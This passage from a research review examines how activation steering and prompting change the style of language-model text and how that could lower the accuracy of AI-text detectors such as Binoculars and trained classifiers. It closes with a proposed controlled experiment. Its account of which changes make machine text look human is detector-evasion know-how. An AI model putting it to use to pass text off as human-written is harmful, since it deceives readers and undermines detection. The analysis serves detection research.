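Kuznetsov and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations at every token, with 14 strengths in both directions. They used GPT-4o to describe how the text changed across sets of 50 generations in which a feature became gradually stronger or weaker.

| Feature | When weakened | When strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | short, choppy sentences | long sentences with many clauses |
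| Assertiveness | hedged claims | definite claims, even about speculation |
| Introductions | concise, sometimes abrupt | a long build-up before the main point |
| Repetition | underdeveloped explanations | sentences that circle around one idea |
| Formality | casual language | dense, academic language |

Ardoin and colleagues report no detector scores for the steered texts in the paper or its appendices. Their work links the steering only to GPT-4o's descriptions of style, although they write that it causally links the steering to detectability.

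The descriptions are uncertain. GPT-4o was told that one hidden feature was changing and instructed to look for its "hidden meaning", which encourages it to find a pattern. Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't use a random direction for comparison or check the descriptions by counting clauses, hedging words or repeated phrases.

Some of the published examples don't match GPT-4o's descriptions of the features. GPT-4o described another feature as controlling background detail, with brief, surface-level facts when it is weakened. But the model added that Neil Armstrong was a former Navy pilot, test pilot and engineer when the feature was weakened, and wrote "What a cool guy!" when it was strengthened.

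The evidence for formality is weaker still. The paper lists one feature as a strong formality indicator but reports steering results for a different one, which activates when the model reads direct advice such as "you should". When Kuznetsov and colleagues steered with this second feature at full strength, the model completed a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon with "an international organization that you should contact to check with your local office". This sounds bureaucratic but is also nonsense, and a detector could respond to either the tone or the incoherence.

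The complexity feature was active on numbers, brackets and scientific-looking words, and one of its strongest activations was on a text that had broken down into a list numbered up to 90. Steering with the feature reportedly produced nested clauses. It isn't clear that a text with more nested clauses would activate the feature more, let alone raise another detector's score.

Strengthening these features would still probably make text easier for some detectors to identify, but the same change could affect two detectors in opposite ways. Weakening the complexity feature might remove a pattern that a trained classifier relies on, while the resulting short, plain sentences might be more predictable and therefore score as more machine-like on a likelihood detector.

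Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that detection becomes difficult when the style of the prompt changes. They base this mainly on differences between existing datasets, where student essays and Yelp reviews were the hardest to classify. Those datasets also differ in subject and length, and the steering experiments don't confirm the conclusion.

### What each kind of detector should register

Each entry in this table is a prediction of how steering should affect one kind of detector, based on the property the detector measures rather than on direct tests.

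| Detector | Less predictable wording | Repeated wording | More casual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood and rank | looks more human | looks more machine-like | depends on the scoring model |
| Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars | looks more human | looks more machine-like | little change |
| Trained classifiers | depends on the training texts | depends on the training texts | looks more human if the classifier learned a polished style |
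| Counted features | little change, unless perplexity is on the list | looks more machine-like if repetition is on the list | looks more human where the counts change |
| Activation-based detectors | uncertain | uncertain | looks more human if the direction reflects a polished style |
| Experienced readers | looks worse, but not necessarily more human | looks more machine-like | little change if the ideas and structure stay the same |

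#### Less predictable text

In the "I feel" example, steering towards joy at α = 2 makes the model write "ecstatic" about 95% of the time. When an unsteered model does the scoring, the average Binoculars score for the word after "I feel" rises from 1 to 2.8, which looks more human. Someone who read many of these texts would find them monotonous, but the detector scores each text separately, and "ecstatic" is an unlikely word in each one. Steering away from joy at α = −1 makes the model write "okay" more often and lowers the average score to 0.61, which looks more machine-like.

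Experiments without steering support the prediction that less predictable text looks more human. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors on text that eleven models generated with both greedy decoding and random sampling. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.43 on sampled text from MPT, an older model. Sampled text from older base models was the hardest to detect, and every perfect score came from greedy decoding. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also reports that detection is harder when sampling produces diverse text that overlaps more with human writing under the scoring model.

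Steering makes text less predictable in some cases but not in others. Ardoin and colleagues measured perplexity with and without steering on two tasks, continuing news articles and answering questions. They used five random vectors at the same strength for all four models.

| Model | News: unsteered → steered | Questions: unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 5.80 → 6.39 | 8.12 → 17.99 |
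| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.62 → 8.06 | 6.92 → 7.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.50 → 7.30 | 5.79 → 5.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.76 → 8.27 | 8.49 → 6.85 |

A detector based on these perplexities would score Ministral's steered answers as much more human-like and those of the smallest Llama as more machine-like. A separate quality classifier's score changed by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither shift came with a large change in measured quality. The steering experiments also used a repetition penalty, which could explain part of the difference unless the unsteered texts had the same penalty. The table has no perplexities for human texts, so it can't show how much AUROC would change.

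The second half of the prediction is that text can look more human to a detector while readers find it worse. In an extreme case, the Binoculars detector scored random sequences of tokens as more human than typical human writing. The evidence on steered text is less clear. In Diallo and colleagues' study, vocabulary variety began to fall for most emotions at about the steering strength where readers started to find the texts harder to understand. Some of the worse text may therefore have been more repetitive, which should make it look more machine-like. But shorter texts also use fewer different words, so the drop doesn't prove repetition.

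#### Repetition

If a text repeats one sentence many times, a scoring model might give each next token a probability of 0.95 and 50 other tokens a probability of 0.001 each. If both of Binoculars' models gave these probabilities, it would score the repeated tokens at 0.13, far below its threshold for machine text. Binoculars corrects for how predictable the context is, but it would still classify the repeated text as machine-written because the actual token is much more likely than the average alternative.

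Different steering methods could move the same detector's scores in opposite directions. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the classifier-based method's failures were mostly repetition and the principal-component method's were mostly gibberish. A likelihood detector should score the repetition as more machine-like and the gibberish as more human-like, but nobody appears to have run one on those texts.

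Repetition may not determine a detector's overall score. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered more tokens, repetition and perplexity both rose, so a detector based on perplexity would have scored the more repetitive text as more human-like.

When a text repeats an idea in new words, the wording can remain unpredictable, so a likelihood detector might miss the repetition. A trained classifier or an experienced reader could still detect it, and the SAE feature that identified GPT models so well seems to respond to this kind of repetition.

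#### A change of style

The more a detector depends on formality, the more a steering vector for casual speech should affect it. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's machine-text directions separated polished words from casual ones, and the vector that Liang and Li learned was associated with formal wording. Detectors like these may therefore respond strongly to a casual vector. Binoculars probably would not, since it performed well on the pirate prompt.

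Casual wording can leave other signs of machine text in place. In COLING, almost every text from GPT-4o contained double line breaks, which were much less common in human texts. A vector that adds contractions and slang would not obviously change paragraph spacing. It also might not change other clues that experienced readers use, such as generic ideas or quotations in which every speaker sounds alike. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) found that even text tuned against detectors can keep a recognisable style.

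### What happens with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's style, and researchers have measured their effect on detection. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The replies were meant to imitate particular users or, on Bluesky, groups of similar users. The researchers wanted to know whether language models can realistically stand in for people in social science simulations.

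The detector was BERT, fine-tuned on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested on other replies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the prompt included only a description of the user, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. The researchers then added steps one at a time.

| Step added | Effect on the detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | little change, sometimes an increase |
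| Examples of the user's replies | a fall of about 2–6% |
| Related posts by the user | a further fall of about 2–10% |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | mixed, with increases for several base models |

Concrete examples of a person's writing worked better than a description of it, and fine-tuning, the most elaborate step, was unreliable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the smaller models. The detector still identified 70% to 80% of the optimised replies correctly.

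Pagan and colleagues trained a new detector for each version of the replies to test whether any usable clues remained. A detector trained only on the original replies might have failed because the old clues had disappeared, even if new ones had replaced them. A second classifier, which used counted features, indicates what those clues were. For the original replies on X, the number of hashtags and emojis mattered most. After optimisation, average word length was the most important feature on all three platforms.

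The replies that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. Median cosine similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. The study lacks the baseline needed to interpret these figures, which is how similar two people's replies to the same post would be. A lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean a worse reply, because people can respond to a post in many sensible ways.

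One of the paper's results suggests that human-likeness and faithfulness to meaning are closer to unrelated, though the paper describes them as competing goals. Each model wrote 20 candidate replies to a post. The candidate that a classifier scored as most human was also the closest in meaning to the real reply about 5% to 10% of the time. The expected rate would be 5% if the two qualities were unrelated and lower if they strongly competed.

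These results are only an analogy for steering. The steering method closest to giving a model examples of someone's writing is Zhang and colleagues' StyleVector, which turns such examples into a steering vector. If it affects detection in a similar way, steered text should be somewhat harder to detect than the model's default text, but should still contain clues that a detector trained on steered examples can use.

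### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have people and several models answer the same prompts. It needs more than one model because the choice of model can affect detectability more than anything done to the text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Binoculars' AUROC varied by 0.57 between setups, while the most damaging attack lowered it by 0.18. Each model would answer every prompt in four ways.

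| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No steering | gives the baseline |
| Steering towards a casual style | shows the effect of the style vector |
| Steering with a random vector | shows the effect of disturbing the model |
| A prompt asking for a casual style | shows the effect of the style without steering |

Some of the people would write in their usual style and others in a casual one. Without the casual human texts, a detector might separate the steered texts from the human ones by their casual style alone.

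**The random vector.** A random vector of the same length as the style vector usually does less damage. The experiment therefore needs two random conditions, one with equal length and one scaled until the text is about as fluent as the text from the style vector. If $A$ is a detector's AUROC against the same human texts, the main result is

$$A_{\text{style}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

This removes the part of the change that any disturbance of similar size would have caused. Pletenev's results suggest this part could be large.

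Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered model's internal state. A model steered to sound casual would therefore differ internally from one prompted to sound equally casual. But an AI-text detector receives only the words, and two different internal states can produce the same words. If detectors scored the two models' texts differently despite their equal style, the method used to change the style must also have affected the wording in other ways.

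The researchers would fix the steering strength before running any detector, using separate prompts and judging the answers only on how casual, fluent and relevant they were. They would keep every answer, even the bad ones, because discarding failures from one condition would make that condition look better than it is. All texts would have the same length limit, and the researchers would report repetition and gibberish separately.

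The test should include five detectors: a likelihood detector, one that compares words with their alternatives, a trained classifier, a classifier that uses counted features, and one that reads activations. None should use the model that wrote the text. The trained detectors would have two versions, one never trained on steered text and one retrained on steered answers to other prompts. The first version shows whether an existing detector still works, and the retrained version shows whether the text still contains usable evidence of its origin.

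*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the Turing test. People may fail to identify machine text because it contains no evidence of its source or because they don't use the evidence it contains. In experiments with more than 3,800 human interrogators, people found GPT-5's responses harder to identify than GPT-4's, but when the models were the interrogators, GPT-5 used the available evidence better than GPT-4 did.

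The readers in the steering experiment wouldn't know how any text was produced. One group would rate the style and quality of the texts, and another would judge whether a person or a machine wrote each one, so that one judgment doesn't influence the other. The second group should include both frequent and occasional users of language models, because the two can differ greatly in accuracy.

With 500 human and 500 machine texts, an AUROC near 0.9 would have a margin of error of about ±0.02, which is small enough to detect a moderate change in AUROC. But 500 human texts are too few to measure performance at a false-positive rate of 1%, because the threshold would depend on the five highest-scoring ones. Several thousand human texts would give a much steadier threshold.

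The possible results would have different explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Readers find the text more casual, but detectors work as well as before | Steering changed the perceived style but not detectability. |
| Existing detectors do worse, but retrained ones work as well as before | Steering replaced some signs of machine text with others. |
| The random vector changes detector scores as much as the style vector | The disturbance changed the scores, not the style. |
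| Steering and prompting change the scores equally, and the random vector doesn't | The style itself affects the detectors. |
| Existing and retrained detectors both do worse, at equal quality and beyond the effect of the random vector | Steering made the text harder to distinguish from human writing. |
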